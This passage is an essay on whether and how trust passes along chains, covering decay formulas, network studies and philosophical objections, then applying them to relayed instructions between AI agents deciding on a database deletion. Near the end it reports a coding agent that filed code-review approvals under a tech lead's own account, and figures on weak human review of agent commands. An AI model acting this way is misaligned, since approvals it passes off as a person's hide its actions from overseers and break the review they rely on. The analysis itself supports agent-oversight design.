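t = 1/(1/t₁ + 1/t₂)

Four links of 0.9 then give a trust value of 0.225, about a third of what multiplication gives. Two links of 1 give only 0.5, because under this rule only a link with infinite trust leaves a chain's value unchanged. Both rules meet the requirement, so we can't tell from the algebra alone which is closer to the truth.

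### Non-increase as an axiom

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2004), in *Trust Modeling and Evaluation for Ad Hoc Networks*, also studied wireless devices, some of which drop the messages they should forward. They measure trust by certainty. If p is the probability that a device will forward a message, the uncertainty in bits is the entropy

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Trust T is 1 − H(p) when p is at least 0.5, and H(p) − 1 when p is lower. T ranges from −1, when the device is certain to drop the message, to 1, when it is certain to forward it, and is 0 when the two are equally likely. If p is 0.9, T is about 0.53.

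One of their four axioms is that passing trust on cannot increase it. If R is A's trust in B's recommendations, then:

|T(A, C)| ≤ min(|R(A, B)|, |T(B, C)|)

The rule applies only when R is positive, because Sun and colleagues ignore recommendations from members whom A distrusts.

Because of the absolute values, this limits certainty rather than trust. Suppose Bob is fairly sure that Carol will drop messages, with a trust of −0.8, and Alice's trust in Bob's recommendations is 0.5. Multiplying the two gives −0.4, so Alice trusts Carol more than Bob does but is less certain about her. Projected probability in subjective logic behaves the same way, except that the base rate in this model is always 0.5.

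Sun and colleagues give two rules that satisfy the axiom. The first multiplies the trust values. Four links with a probability of 0.9 each then give a trust of 0.08, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.66. The second works with the probabilities directly:

p(A, C) = p(A, B) × p(B, C) + (1 − p(A, B)) × (1 − p(B, C))

This is the noisy channel in the table, and it gives 0.705. To derive this rule, Sun and colleagues had to decide how likely Carol is to forward a message if Bob's recommendation is wrong. They chose 1 − p(B, C), because the axiom requires Alice to learn nothing from an adviser who is right half the time.

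The axiom also permits the weakest-link rule, and a rule under which Alice learns nothing from anybody, so it can exclude a bad rule without identifying the right one. Designers often choose a rate of decay without deriving it. For example, *A novel incomplete hesitant fuzzy information supplement and clustering method* (2024) multiplies trust values to simulate how trust is lost as it passes between members of a large decision-making group.

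### Deriving decay from errors

A model of how messages go wrong can explain why trust should fall and how fast. Suppose the message is either "the clutch is worn" or "the clutch is fine", and it passes through several steps to reach Alice. At each step it stays the same with probability p and flips with probability 1 − p, independently of the other steps.

To find the probability P that Alice receives the original message, give each step the value +1 if the message stays the same and −1 if it flips. The average value of a step is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. Alice receives the original message if the number of flips is even, which means that the values of all the steps multiply to +1. The average of this product is 2P − 1. Because the steps are independent, it also equals the product of their separate averages:

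2P − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)…(2pₙ − 1)

The quantity 2p − 1 measures how much better a step is than a coin toss. It is 0 for a step that is right half the time and 1 for a perfect step. For a step that is right 90% of the time it is 0.8, and 0.8⁴ is 0.41, so P is 0.705 after four such steps. The advantage over a coin toss halves roughly every three steps at 90% accuracy and every 34 steps at 99%.

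If every step is right more than half the time, each factor lies between 0 and 1. Multiplying by another factor reduces the result, unless the new step is perfect and leaves it unchanged. Non-increase and per-hop decay therefore follow from how errors accumulate and don't have to be assumed.

P is higher than the product, 0.656, because an even number of flips cancels out. The product is the probability that no step flips the message. The probability of exactly two flips is 6 × 0.9² × 0.1², or about 0.049, and the probability of four is 0.0001. Adding both to 0.656 gives 0.705.

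The subjective logic figure of 0.828 comes from the same equation, but 0.9 has a different meaning. In subjective logic, a link of (0.9, 0, 0.1) represents a source who knows the answer with probability 0.9 and otherwise gives no information. If the source guesses whenever he doesn't know, he is right 95% of the time, and 2 × 0.95 − 1 = 0.9. Four links give 0.9⁴ = 0.656, so P = (1 + 0.656)/2 = 0.828.

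As with the erratic adviser, it is a mistake to treat a source's share of correct reports as the probability that he knows the answer. Here, that mistake would raise Alice's estimate for the chain from 0.705 to 0.828.

Information theory extends the argument to messages of any kind. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the average number of bits by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X. The data processing inequality applies when Z depends on X only through Y, as when Alice hears about the clutch only from Bob. In that case:

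I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Bob can't add information about the clutch by changing the report he received, whether he shortens it, softens it or makes one kind of mistake more often than another. If both versions of the clutch message are equally likely at the start, Alice gets 0.53 bits of information after one step, 0.32 after two, 0.20 after three and 0.12 after four.

The information that reaches Alice also can't exceed what the weakest link lets through, and it equals that limit only if the other links lose nothing that matters. A rule that always returns the weakest link's value therefore gives the best case instead of a typical one. Because the inequality also allows a perfect copy, it proves only that information can't increase along the chain, and a strict decrease at every hop requires every step to lose some information.

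A loss of information doesn't always mean a lower probability. Suppose 90% of the town's mechanics are good, and Alice hears either "good" or "bad" about Carol through steps that are each right 90% of the time. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that Carol is good:

| What Alice hears | After one step | After four steps | After very many steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Good" | 0.988 | 0.956 | 0.9 |
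| "Bad" | 0.5 | 0.790 | 0.9 |

Praise and warnings both affect Alice's estimate less as they pass through more people, so her estimate moves towards the base rate, as it does in subjective logic.

### When the derivation fails

The derivation assumes that intermediaries add no evidence of their own, that their errors are independent, and that Alice can't check the original message. If any of these assumptions is false, trust may not fall as the equation predicts.

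Intermediaries often add evidence of their own. Suppose Dave starts with no view about Carol, a mechanic, and Frank, who is right 80% of the time, tells him she is good. Dave then has Carol repair his car, and his own judgement of mechanics is right 90% of the time. If he also judges her good, the odds that she is good are 4 × 9, or 36 to 1, a probability of 0.973. Dave's recommendation is now worth more than the one he received, so trust has risen along the chain. The data processing inequality doesn't apply because his report depends on Carol's work directly as well as through Frank. An accurate model would give Dave his own link to Carol and fuse the two pieces of evidence.

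Errors that aren't independent can make a chain either better or worse than the equation predicts. Suppose Bob translates reports into French using a dictionary in which the words for "worn" and "fine" are swapped in one technical sense, which comes up in a tenth of the reports. Dave translates them back with the same dictionary. Each mistranslates a tenth of the reports, but Dave's mistake always reverses Bob's, so every report arrives correctly. The equation for independent errors would give a probability of 0.82 that a report arrives correctly.

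A shared cause of failure can also make the weakest-link rule exactly right. If four couriers all have to cross the same bridge, which is closed one day in ten, their chain works 90% of the time, and so would a chain of fifty. At the other extreme, each of four steps might reverse a different tenth of the messages. Only 60% would then arrive correctly, less than the simple product of about 66%.

Alice can sometimes check that a report is still what Bob wrote, however long the chain is. If Bob signs it and she has his genuine public key, she can verify the signature even after fifty strangers have passed the report along. Any of them could lose it, but if one of them altered it, the signature would no longer match. A longer chain therefore gives her no more reason to doubt that the words are Bob's, though she still has to judge whether he is right.

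PGP's classic rule has no decay partly because Alice's software checks every signature and she judges every introducer herself. But introducers can still make mistakes when they check identities. A chain of four signatures that starts with Alice's own has three introducers. If each is independently reliable with probability 0.9, all three are reliable with probability 0.729. Checking signatures can't prevent this drop in reliability, and the classic rule ignores it.

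### What data show about distance

Much of the research on real social networks builds on Jennifer Golbeck's work. Her TidalTrust algorithm estimates Alice's trust in Carol by averaging what Alice's trusted neighbours report, weighting each report by Alice's trust in that neighbour. With only one neighbour, the weight cancels out, so (0.9 × 0.9)/0.9 is 0.9. TidalTrust would therefore give 0.9 for the chain in the table, however long it was. It deals with distance by using only the shortest paths.

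Golbeck tested her methods on simulated and real networks in her doctoral dissertation, *Computing and Applying Trust in Web-based Social Networks* (2005), and concluded that they could be quite accurate. She also built FilmTrust, a website that recommends films based on trust between users. For users whose opinions differed from the average, she found that its recommendations were more accurate than those of other techniques. This is evidence that people's trust in each other contains useful information about their tastes, but it doesn't isolate the effect of an extra hop.

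Verbiest, Cornelis and colleagues (2012), in *Trust and Distrust Aggregation Enhanced with Path Length Incorporation*, tested path length more directly. Their data came from CouchSurfing, a website where travellers find free places to stay, and covered 397,471 users and about 2.7 million statements of trust. Users recorded how much they trusted and how well they knew one another, and the researchers converted each pair of answers into a degree of trust and a degree of distrust. They then hid one statement at a time, 10,000 times, and predicted it from the remaining paths.

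The table compares three versions of one of their best methods. The error is the sum of the average mistakes in the degrees of trust and distrust, and ranges from 0 to 2.

| Paths used | Statements the method could predict | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Two links only | 57.5% | 0.2893 |
| Two and three links, with no adjustment for length | 66.8% | 0.2943 |
| Two and three links, with more weight on shorter paths | 66.8% | 0.2886 |

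Including three-link paths allowed predictions for 937 more statements but raised the average error by a little under 2%. Giving shorter paths more weight removed the increase in error. A simple weighted average worked best when a three-link path had less than 2% of the weight of a two-link path. Three-link paths usually far outnumber shorter ones, so they would otherwise dominate the average.

Verbiest and colleagues conclude that longer paths contain more errors, but one of their results complicates this. When they used only the shortest paths available for each pair, whether two links or three, predictions were slightly better than with two-link paths alone on a second measure, which penalises large mistakes more heavily. Both versions make the same predictions for pairs with a two-link path, so the improvement must come from the 937 extra statements. By this measure, the method predicted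 those statements slightly better than the rest, despite having only three-link paths for them.

The extra pairs may have been easier to predict. Even so, the study is better evidence for preferring short paths when they exist than for a fixed loss of trust at every hop. But when a pair had only one two-link path, relying on it alone produced more large errors than adding the three-link paths. A single short path can depend too much on one person's unusual opinion.

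This study's rule for combining links doesn't lower trust just because a chain is longer. It takes minimums and maximums, so a chain in which every link has a trust of 0.9 and a distrust of 0.1 gives those same values at any length. The researchers didn't test paths longer than three links because the calculations became too demanding.

Richters and Peixoto examined much longer distances, but they assumed that trust multiplies along a path. In a random network as dense as the core of the PGP web, a hundredfold increase in membership lengthens the typical path by only about 2.3 links. If every link has a trust value of 0.9, the extra links lower trust by about a fifth.

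They also applied the multiplication rule to the core, which had 39,796 keys and 301,498 signatures. PGP users can record how carefully they checked a key, but they almost never do, so the researchers invented the trust values. They gave most signatures a value of 0.5 and a chosen share a value of 1, then compared three ways of placing the stronger signatures. Average trust between members was highest when the stronger signatures were on the busiest routes through the network, many of which ran through large hubs. It was lowest when they were inside close-knit groups, and random placement fell in between.

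The share of strong links was the same in all three arrangements, so the average strength of the links doesn't determine how much trust remains after several hops. Strong links inside a close-knit group do little for distant members, who still have to reach the group through weaker links. Strong links on the busiest routes favoured the hubs and the members connected only to them, while strong links inside groups favoured members with a moderate number of signatures.

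## When trust should not be treated as transitive

Discounting rules produce a trust value even for a chain that makes no sense. If Alice trusts Bob at 0.9 and Bob trusts Carol at 0.9, multiplying gives 0.81, even when Bob rated Carol's babysitting and Alice needs her brakes repaired. Alice should reject this chain rather than discount it further, because a lower number would still be misleading. Philosophers and security researchers argue that she should also reject some chains that look much more sensible.

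### Different purposes and standards

Jøsang calls trust only conditionally transitive because its purposes may not match, as with Carol's babysitting. In 2005 he and Simon Pope described the conditions as semantic constraints, because they concern what the trust is about rather than how strong it is. The stakes can matter as much as the type of task. Christianson (2013), in *Living in an Impossible World*, quotes the security writer Bruce Schneier, who would trust a person to repay a loan of $10 but would not trust the same person with $10,000.

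Even when the purpose and the stakes match, Bob and Alice may judge mechanics by different standards. In *Trust Transfer in Distributed Systems*, Dong, Russello and Dulay treat each person's trust as a policy, or list of requirements. Bob's trust transfers to Alice if anybody who meets his requirements must also meet hers. Suppose Alice wants a mechanic with at least ten years' experience. If Bob requires fifteen, she can rely on his approval, but if he requires only five, his approval doesn't show that the mechanic meets her standard. Distrust transfers in the opposite direction, from Alice to Bob, when he requires fifteen years, because a mechanic who fails her requirement must also fail his.

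This also explains why a change of purpose breaks a chain. People choose a mechanic for experience and a car salesman for discounts, so meeting one standard doesn't imply meeting the other. Two advisers can sometimes cover different requirements. If Frank wants someone with at least ten years' experience who charges no more than £200, he can combine the approval of an adviser who insists on fifteen years with that of one who won't pay more than £180, though neither approval would be enough alone.

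Alice has to know Bob's policy, but a rating of 0.9 doesn't reveal it. Dong and colleagues point out that people often ask a friend why he recommends somebody, and that comments on review sites give similar clues. If Alice knows Bob well, she may be able to guess his standards without asking.

### Skill at judging others

Falcone and Castelfranchi, in *Transitivity in Trust*, describe a patient who trusts his doctor, who in turn trusts a certain mechanic. If garages frequently swindle the doctor, the patient has no reason to share her trust in the mechanic. The same problem can arise even when both people are trusted with the same task. John trusts Mary to organise scientific meetings, and she trusts Peter to do the same. John's trust extends to Peter only if we also assume that someone who does the job well can tell who else would do it well.

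That premise is often reasonable. The philosopher Mark Alfano argues in *The Topology of Communities of Trust* that people who are competent in a field can usually recognise competence in others. Pianists, for example, are better than most people at judging other pianists. Mary's successful meetings are therefore some evidence that she can judge organisers, though a record of good recommendations would be better evidence.

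The usual reply is to separate referral trust from functional trust, so that a chain needs evidence about Mary's advice and not just her work. Falcone and Castelfranchi think Jøsang's version of this reply is too narrow, because it covers whether advisers are sincere but not whether they are competent. Their criticism fits the opposite belief favouring operator, which models a distrusted adviser as saying the reverse of what he thinks, but not the uncertainty favouring operator, which models him as someone who doesn't know. Jøsang's mechanic example also includes competence, since Bob must know a good mechanic as well as give his honest opinion.

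Still, a single rating for an adviser combines honesty and expertise, and Alice might want to treat them differently. If Bob is honest but naive about garages, she can ask him what Carol charged and whether the fault came back, then judge the answers herself. This won't work if he is an expert who lies.

### Trust without consent

In *Why isn't trust transitive?*, Christianson and Harbison (1997) object to automatic transitivity even if Bob is an excellent judge, because it would let him add to the people Alice trusts without her consent, and sometimes without her knowledge. They call this "unintensional transitivity". In logic, a relation is intensional if it depends on how somebody understands the world, not only on how the world is. Automatic transitivity would change whom Alice trusts regardless of what she understands or believes.

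Suppose Alice knows that Rob is a thief, but Bob doesn't and decides to trust him. If trust is automatically transitive, Alice's trust in Bob now extends to Rob, and if Bob keeps his decision private, she may not find out until Rob has stolen from her.

An unwelcome consequence doesn't prove that an inference is invalid, so Christianson also tries to derive automatic transitivity from reasonable assumptions and looks for the step that fails. His 2013 paper defines trusting someone about a subject as believing what they say about it, and splits this trust into two parts. Alice trusts Bob's competence if she believes whatever she thinks he believes. She trusts his honesty if she thinks he believes whatever he says.

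Now suppose Alice trusts Bob's competence and honesty about clutches, Bob trusts Carol about clutches, and Carol tells Alice that her clutch is worn. The attempted proof runs as follows:

1. If Bob knew what Carol had said, he would believe that the clutch is worn, because he trusts her.
2. Alice trusts Bob's competence, so she would believe what he would believe.
3. Alice should therefore believe Carol, which amounts to trusting her.

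The proof must be wrong, because it would work just as well if Bob were a liar. The mistake is in the first step, which assumes that what Carol said to Alice would mean the same thing to Bob.

In Christianson's counterexample, the same message means different things to Alice and Bob. Carol keeps a backup copy of Bob's secret key. While Bob is offline, a power failure threatens her system, and she must either broadcast the key so that he can recover it or destroy it to keep it secret. Bob has told Carol which matters more to him, but Alice doesn't know his preference. Carol gives Alice a string of characters and asks her to tell Bob that this is his key. Bob knows that the message means Carol has destroyed the key. Alice takes it literally and believes something false. Bob hasn't betrayed Alice's trust, because he has told her nothing, and Carol has done what Bob trusted her to do.

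A person's beliefs don't follow from the facts alone. Alice may trust somebody called Bob and distrust somebody called Rob without realising that they are the same man. Similarly, she can't work out what Bob would believe from what Carol told her unless she also knows how Bob would understand it.

Christianson's remedy is to make trust depend on who is speaking to whom. Alice believes what Bob tells her, and she can choose to assume more, for example that she can rely on anything he announces publicly. Bob's private beliefs and Carol's statements do not change whom Alice trusts.

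This objection counts strongly against automatic transitivity but only weakly against recommendations. Jøsang's account of transitivity already assumes that Bob tells Alice he trusts Carol, and Alice can then decide how much weight to give his opinion. PGP's classic rule goes further and does not pass on introducer trust at all.

Delegation is a harder case. When Alice gives Bob a level-2 trust signature, she agrees in advance to accept introducers he chooses. She has consented to a type of risk and limited the length of the chain, but she hasn't approved any particular person. That may be enough for a company's address book. But if the wrong person could do her serious harm, Alice needs to know whom Bob has named and be able to refuse them.

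### Trust as exposure to risk

Reputation researchers usually want more trust. Jøsang describes it as a catalyst for online business, and reputation systems are meant to help strangers deal with each other. Christianson calls this the supply side of trust and asks about the demand side, or why anybody needs trust. He answers that people use it as a substitute for knowledge. If Alice could be certain how Bob would behave, she wouldn't need to trust him. He borrows an example from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, in which Alice feels safe in a room with a psychopath who is shackled to the wall. She relies on the shackles and doesn't trust the psychopath.

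If trust always involves risk, a system that requires less trust is better, other things being equal. Christianson calls the effort to limit trust "trust confinement". Involuntary transitivity works against confinement because it adds risks that Alice can't see.

His main example is a traditional hierarchy of certification authorities. Edwina wants George's public key. Her local authority doesn't know it and asks the authority above, which doesn't know it either and asks George's local authority. To accept the answer, Edwina has to assume that each authority is right to trust the next. Another user's request might travel through the same authorities in the opposite direction, so they must all trust one another, and every user ends up trusting the whole hierarchy.

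The number of people Alice depends on can grow quickly with each hop. If everybody trusts ten others, with no overlap, she depends on 10 people at one hop, 100 at two and 1,000 at three. Suppose each person has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being dishonest or hacked. The chance that at least one is compromised is then about 1% among her ten direct contacts and about 67% among all 1,110 people.

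Limiting transitive trust matters most when any one of the people Alice trusts through others could harm her. *Transitive Trust*, a Columbia University lecture slide, gives the example of single sign-on, in which one login opens many services, and describes a network of trust as being as secure as its weakest link. If links fail independently, the network is less secure than that, because each link in the example is 99.9% safe and the chance that all of them hold is lower. A recommendation usually influences Alice less after passing through three people than after passing through one, but when trust gives people access to her money or data, a person three hops away may be able to do as much damage as Bob.

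Reputation researchers can reply that their systems change behaviour as well as beliefs. A seller who wants future customers has a reason to treat the present one well, which makes dealing with strangers safer. The researchers can also reply that some indirect trust is unavoidable. *Quantifying and qualifying trust* (2010) calls it indispensable for online commerce and key distribution, but warns that people can farm, market and hijack trust to abuse it. Christianson agrees that nobody can do without trust online.

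Much of the disagreement arises because "trust" has two meanings. Reputation systems estimate how reliable someone is, whereas Christianson asks who has the power to harm Alice. Alice may believe that Bob is reliable without depending on him, and she may depend on someone she considers unreliable because she has no alternative or because her insurer will cover the loss.

Her expected loss depends on both the chance of a loss and its size. A 1% chance of losing 20,000 costs her 200 on average, while a 5% chance of losing 1,000 costs her 50. A reputation system can help her find a more reliable partner, but in this case she would do better with a less reliable partner who can't take as much.

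More trust is clearly harmful when it exceeds what reliability justifies. Jøsang recalls that online banks used to tell customers to look for a padlock in their web browser. The padlock encouraged people to bank online, but browsers also displayed it on fraudulent sites, so it gave them a false sense of security.

Alice can sometimes avoid the choice by checking the result. In another of Christianson's examples, Bob issues a security certificate for her software after Carol has tested it. Alice's reliance on Bob automatically extends to Carol, even if Alice doesn't know that Carol exists. But the tests are public, so if Alice has the skill, she can repeat them instead of trusting Bob or Carol to have done them properly.

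### Commitments that don't transfer

Christianson also describes a chain that fails although everybody in it is honest. Bob recommends Carol's garage to Alice because Carol has always given him excellent service. Bob's trust in Carol is justified and he has told Alice the truth, but Carol treats him well because she fancies him, so Alice gets a worse deal.

Falcone and Castelfranchi explain the failure by separating Carol's competence from her willingness. Her competence is fairly stable from one customer to the next, but her willingness can depend on friendship, gratitude, shared values or an obligation to a particular person. Bob's trust may even have made Carol more reliable, if she works harder because he depends on her, but Alice's trust might not have that effect.

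The Overcoming Bias post *The transitivity of trust* gives the example of a secret. Suppose you tell a close friend something private, and she asks whether she can tell a friend of hers who, she says, is just as trustworthy. If each had a 1% chance of letting you down, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.99², or just under 2%. Most people would worry more than that figure suggests. According to the post, friends behave unusually well towards each other because they expect to go on dealing with each other. Your friend has therefore mostly seen how her friend treats her, which may be better than how that friend would treat you.

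Discounting can't correct the error that arises when a service provider treats the recommender better than the person asking. Suppose Carol, a mechanic, does a good job on 95% of her friends' cars and 60% of strangers' cars. Her friend Bob honestly reports 0.95 to Alice, who is a stranger to Carol. If Alice keeps 90% of the gap between his figure and a base rate of 0.5, she gets 0.905, which is still far too high. A thousand more visits by Bob would make his figure more precise but no closer to 0.6. Alice needs reports from customers whom Carol treats as strangers.

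The objection is weaker when the reason for good behaviour is impersonal. If Carol works well for anyone who pays, Alice can become a customer on the same terms as Bob. Falcone and Castelfranchi also describe a charitable person who helps anybody in need, whom Alice can trust if she is in the same need as Bob.

Bob can also replace the missing commitment with his own. Christianson mentions a version of trust, called Trust*, that is transitive because people underwrite one another. Suppose a botched repair would cost Alice 300 and Bob promises to pay her that amount if Carol fails. Alice then needs to trust only that Bob will pay. If Bob knows Carol through Dave, he can ask Dave for the same guarantee, and the chain can include any number of people, each dealing only with somebody they know. But a guarantee is worth no more than the guarantor can pay, and money won't repair every kind of damage.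 In *A non-transitive trust model for key distribution*, Herald, Clarke and Christianson also treat trust as non-transitive and try to reduce the risk to each user.

### Transitivity as an ideal

Alfano argues that trust is transitive when it works as it should. In a blog post, *Normative trust as an equivalence relation*, he accepts that people often trust someone who trusts a person they distrust, but he thinks something has gone wrong when they do. If you tell a friend your secrets and learn that she repeats them all to a sibling you distrust, you will probably stop telling her things. If you give a contractor a job and he passes part of it to a firm you distrust, you may stop trusting the contractor too.

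Alfano's two examples are convincing, but they don't show that Alice should trust Carol because Bob does. If Alice trusts Bob, Bob trusts Carol and Alice distrusts Carol, there are three ways to restore transitivity. Alice can start trusting Carol, Bob can stop trusting Carol, or Alice can stop trusting Bob. In both examples, the natural response is to trust the intermediary less.

His later paper makes the more modest claim that Bob's trust in Carol gives Alice a reason to trust Carol, which other considerations can outweigh. The paper argues that Bob is probably a good judge of competence, and that if he cares about Alice and has good sense, he won't knowingly send her to somebody who will betray her. The second point shows that Bob means well, but not that Carol cares about Alice. Bob may honestly mistake Carol's loyalty to him for a general virtue.

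Alfano calls Alice's trust in Carol vicarious if Alice trusts Bob in some field, Bob trusts Carol in that field, and Alice trusts Bob's judgement about whom to trust. Getting to know Carol should confirm Alice's trust. If Alice withdraws it instead, she might also begin to doubt Bob.

The gap in the argument is easiest to close in a small group, and Alfano expects few communities to meet the ideal unless they have between three and fifteen members. Members of such a group can all know one another, so Alice can check Bob's judgement against her own experience. They also share an understanding of what they are trusting one another to do, and they hear quickly about a betrayal. For every member to trust every other from direct acquaintance, a group of 15 needs 15 × 14 = 210 one-way relationships, while a group of 150 needs 22,350.

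Alfano draws on the psychiatrist Jonathan Shay, who treated combat veterans and thought a community begins with its third member. Each person has to believe that the other two will protect his interests when he isn't there. Carol lacked this commitment in the garage example, since she had no reason to look after Alice when Bob was away.

Direct links between members also protect them from the person in the middle. Fraudsters and sexual predators often keep their victims apart so that they can't compare experiences. If Alice and Carol know each other, Bob can't as easily tell them different stories. But Alfano warns that close groups tend to favour their own members and distrust outsiders, and he thinks the same mechanisms produce both the benefits and the harm.

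### Conditions for following a chain

These arguments suggest five conditions for Alice to check before she discounts anything:

1. **Recommendation.** Bob has told Alice that he trusts Carol, or has said so publicly in a way that invites her to rely on it. What Carol says about Bob's trust doesn't count.
2. **Purpose and standard.** Bob trusts Carol for the job Alice needs done, at similar stakes, and his requirements are at least as strict as hers.
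3. **Judgement and honesty.** Alice has some evidence that Bob can judge people for this purpose and will report what he thinks.
4. **Position.** Carol's reasons for treating Bob well also apply to Alice, or somebody Alice trusts has guaranteed the result.
5. **Consent.** Alice has agreed to depend on people Bob names, and knows how far the chain may extend and what its members could cost her.

The first three conditions overlap with the constraints that Dong and colleagues derive from a formal logic of belief. Their logic has no equivalent of the fourth condition, because a policy such as "at least ten years' experience" describes Carol but not whom she is working for. All five conditions concern reports and recommendations, not whether Bob has the authority to pass on an order.

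Some of the conditions are matters of degree. Alice needs only some evidence of Bob's judgement to follow the chain, and the stronger that evidence is, the less she discounts his opinion. But no amount of confidence in Bob can make up for a mismatch of purpose, because his praise for someone's babysitting is not evidence about that person's ability to repair brakes.

In a longer chain, each intermediary has to meet the conditions. Suppose Bob has never used Carol's garage and is relying on Dave's opinion. If Bob says only that Carol is good, Alice can't tell whether Dave's standards match hers or whether Carol is Dave's sister. Jøsang recommends that Bob pass on Dave's opinion unaltered, and that people give opinions of their own only from first-hand experience. Alice can then ask about Dave.

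Alice should treat a chain that fails these conditions as no information about Carol, not as a low rating. Her estimate then stays at her base rate for mechanics until she finds better evidence.

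## What the models imply for relayed instructions between AI agents

Unlike a recommendation, which Alice is free to ignore, an instruction asks her to act, and whoever gives it may not have the right to. This difference matters in systems where one AI agent divides up a task and others carry out the parts. OpenAI offers developers a beta version of such a system, in which a root agent can start a tree of subagents that share the same tools. A subagent may never hear from the user. It gets relayed instructions, which means that another agent sends them and says that someone further up the chain gave or approved them.

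Suppose a user asks an orchestrating agent to tidy up a customer database. The orchestrator passes the job to a planning agent, which passes part of it to a dispatching agent. The dispatcher then tells a worker agent that the user has approved deleting the records of inactive customers. The worker has a tool that can delete the records, but it has seen nothing the user wrote.

### Four questions about one deletion

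Before it deletes anything, the worker needs answers to four questions:

1. **Origin.** Did the user say it?
2. **Integrity.** Did the message change on the way?
3. **Authority.** Was the user, or the agent relaying the message, entitled to order the deletion?
4. **Wisdom.** Is deleting the records a good idea?

Origin and integrity are questions about past events. The user may have approved nothing, and the orchestrator may have read approval into a vague remark. Or the user may have approved archiving the records, which the planner shortened to "removing" and the dispatcher changed to "deleting". In both cases the worker is judging a statement at the end of a trust chain, as Alice does when Bob tells her that the clutch is worn. The relays' past accuracy is evidence about whether the statement is true, so discounting is a reasonable way to weigh it.

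The reliability of the relays affects how sure the worker can be that the user gave an order, but not whether the user had the right to give it. Suppose all three relays are perfectly reliable, but the user is a temporary employee with no right to delete customer data. Discounting makes the worker certain that the user ordered the deletion, even though the user had no right to order it. If the user instead owns the database and the dispatcher is unreliable, the worker has a reason to doubt that the user gave the order, but not that the user was entitled to give it.

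The user's entitlement is also a fact, so the worker can assign it a probability, but being 90% sure of having permission does not give the worker partial permission. The relays are also unreliable sources about who has permission. The database should have a list of who may delete what, and the worker can check it instead of estimating how much to trust the dispatcher.

A deletion may be unwise even if the user owns the records and approves it in plain words, perhaps because the user wrongly believes that a backup exists. The worker may be able to judge this better than anyone above it, because it can see that last night's backup failed. Discounting helps if the dispatcher also reports a second backup, since that is another factual claim. The approval itself is weak evidence that the deletion is wise, even when a person gives it directly. Unless' *Approval is not oversight* (2026) reports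 Anthropic's published figures for its programming agent, Claude Code. Users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission, and human review caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, compared with 89% for an automated check. If one command in a hundred is dangerous and both human figures apply to the same commands, a user's approval lowers the chance that a command is dangerous from 1% to about 0.9%.

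### Authority that passes whole or not at all

Computer security has its own formal account of authority. *Authentication in Distributed Systems: Theory and Practice* (Lampson, Abadi, Burrows and Wobber, 1992) sets out a logic for deciding whether a computer should grant a request. The participants, called principals, include people, programs, machines and cryptographic keys. Principal A "speaks for" principal B if anything A says counts as said by B too. B can create this relation by declaring it, and it is transitive.

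In the deletion case, authority could reach the dispatcher as follows:

1. The user says that the orchestrator speaks for the user.
2. The orchestrator says that the planner speaks for the user. Because the orchestrator speaks for the user, this counts as the user's own statement.
3. The planner says that the dispatcher speaks for the user, which again counts as the user's statement.
4. The dispatcher says "delete the records", so the user says it.

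If the database lets the user delete records, it grants the request. The dispatcher has full authority after three handovers, just as it would after one, and the logic has no way to represent a fraction of that authority, such as 0.857. But if the planner never made its statement, the dispatcher has no authority from the user, however honest and accurate it has been.

In Lampson and colleagues' model, a principal can act in a role with limited rights, such as "editor of test data", so the user can limit the authority they delegate by letting the orchestrator speak for that role only. The role's rights still pass along the chain in full.

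The logic also distinguishes speaking for the user from quoting the user. When the dispatcher says that the user has approved the deletion, the speaker is "the dispatcher quoting the user", a separate principal. The database can give that principal fewer rights than the user has, or none. Another form, "the dispatcher for the user", covers cases where the user has delegated a task and the dispatcher has accepted it. The record shows both names in this case too.

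When a record shows only one name, even the person named may not know where an approval came from. Adam Manji, the technical lead at the startup Bashi AI, examined the approvals his GitHub account had given to his engineers' proposed code changes. A coding agent had submitted all 86 approvals from the period when each change needed a second person's approval. Pipeline Mag's *Agent Approvals Logged as the Tech Lead's* (2026) reports that 71 of the 263 changes that went through this process rested only on an approval the agent had filed under Manji's account. GitHub logged each approval as Manji's own, and he had kept no record of which decisions he had made and which he had delegated. In the terms of the logic, the agent was speaking for Manji when it should have been quoting him or acting for him. If agents had separate accounts, the record would show which approvals they had submitted.

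### When 0.857 is enough

Now let the worker look up the user's rights and find that the user may delete these records. Nothing about the records suggests that deleting them would be unwise, so only origin and integrity remain in doubt. If each relay passes on approvals faithfully with probability 0.95, and their errors are independent (a premise the noisy channel also needed), the probability that all three do so is:

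0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.857

To be cautious, the worker treats any failure in the chain as meaning that the user didn't approve this deletion. Let G be the gain from a deletion the user did approve, and L the loss from one the user didn't. With a probability p that the approval is genuine, acting pays on average if pG is greater than (1 − p)L, which means:

p > L/(L + G)

This is the calculation Alice made about her brakes. With G = 1, the answer depends on how bad a mistaken deletion would be:

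| Loss L | Threshold | p after three relays | Average result of deleting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.857 | +0.57 | Delete |
| 20 | 0.952 | 0.857 | −2.00 | Ask for confirmation |

A loss of 2 might mean a few hours spent restoring the records, and a loss of 20 might mean losing the only copy. The decision changes when the loss is about six times the gain.

Chain length matters in the low-stakes case but hardly at all in the high-stakes one. With L = 2, the worker could accept an approval through seven relays, which give 0.698, but not through eight, which give 0.663. With L = 20, even a single relay at 0.95 falls just short of the 0.952 threshold. Three relays would meet it only if each were right at least 98.4% of the time. Removing a relay or two won't raise trust enough to justify an irreversible deletion, so the worker needs a different kind of evidence.

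The 0.95 also has to measure the share of reported approvals that are true. That share may be much lower than the share of all reports that are true. Suppose users approve deletion in a tenth of the tasks where it comes up, and the chain as a whole reports the user's decision correctly 95% of the time. In 1,000 of these tasks, the worker hears of 95 genuine approvals and 45 false ones. Each reported approval then has a 95/140, or about 0.68, probability of being true, which barely justifies even the low-stakes deletion. This is Jøsang's conditional reasoning again, and it matters most for actions that users seldom approve.

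### A direct check or a signed original

The most obvious remedy is for the worker to ask the user through a channel the relays can't write to. If the answer is always right, the worker deletes the records only when the approval is genuine, and the average result is 0.857 minus the loss caused by asking.

The value of asking depends on what the worker would otherwise do. With L = 20, it would leave the records alone and the result would be 0, so asking is worthwhile if the interruption subtracts less than 0.857. With L = 2, it would delete them and average 0.572, so asking is worthwhile only if the interruption subtracts less than 0.285. Interrupting the user over every small deletion could easily subtract more than that, especially if it teaches the user to approve requests without reading them.

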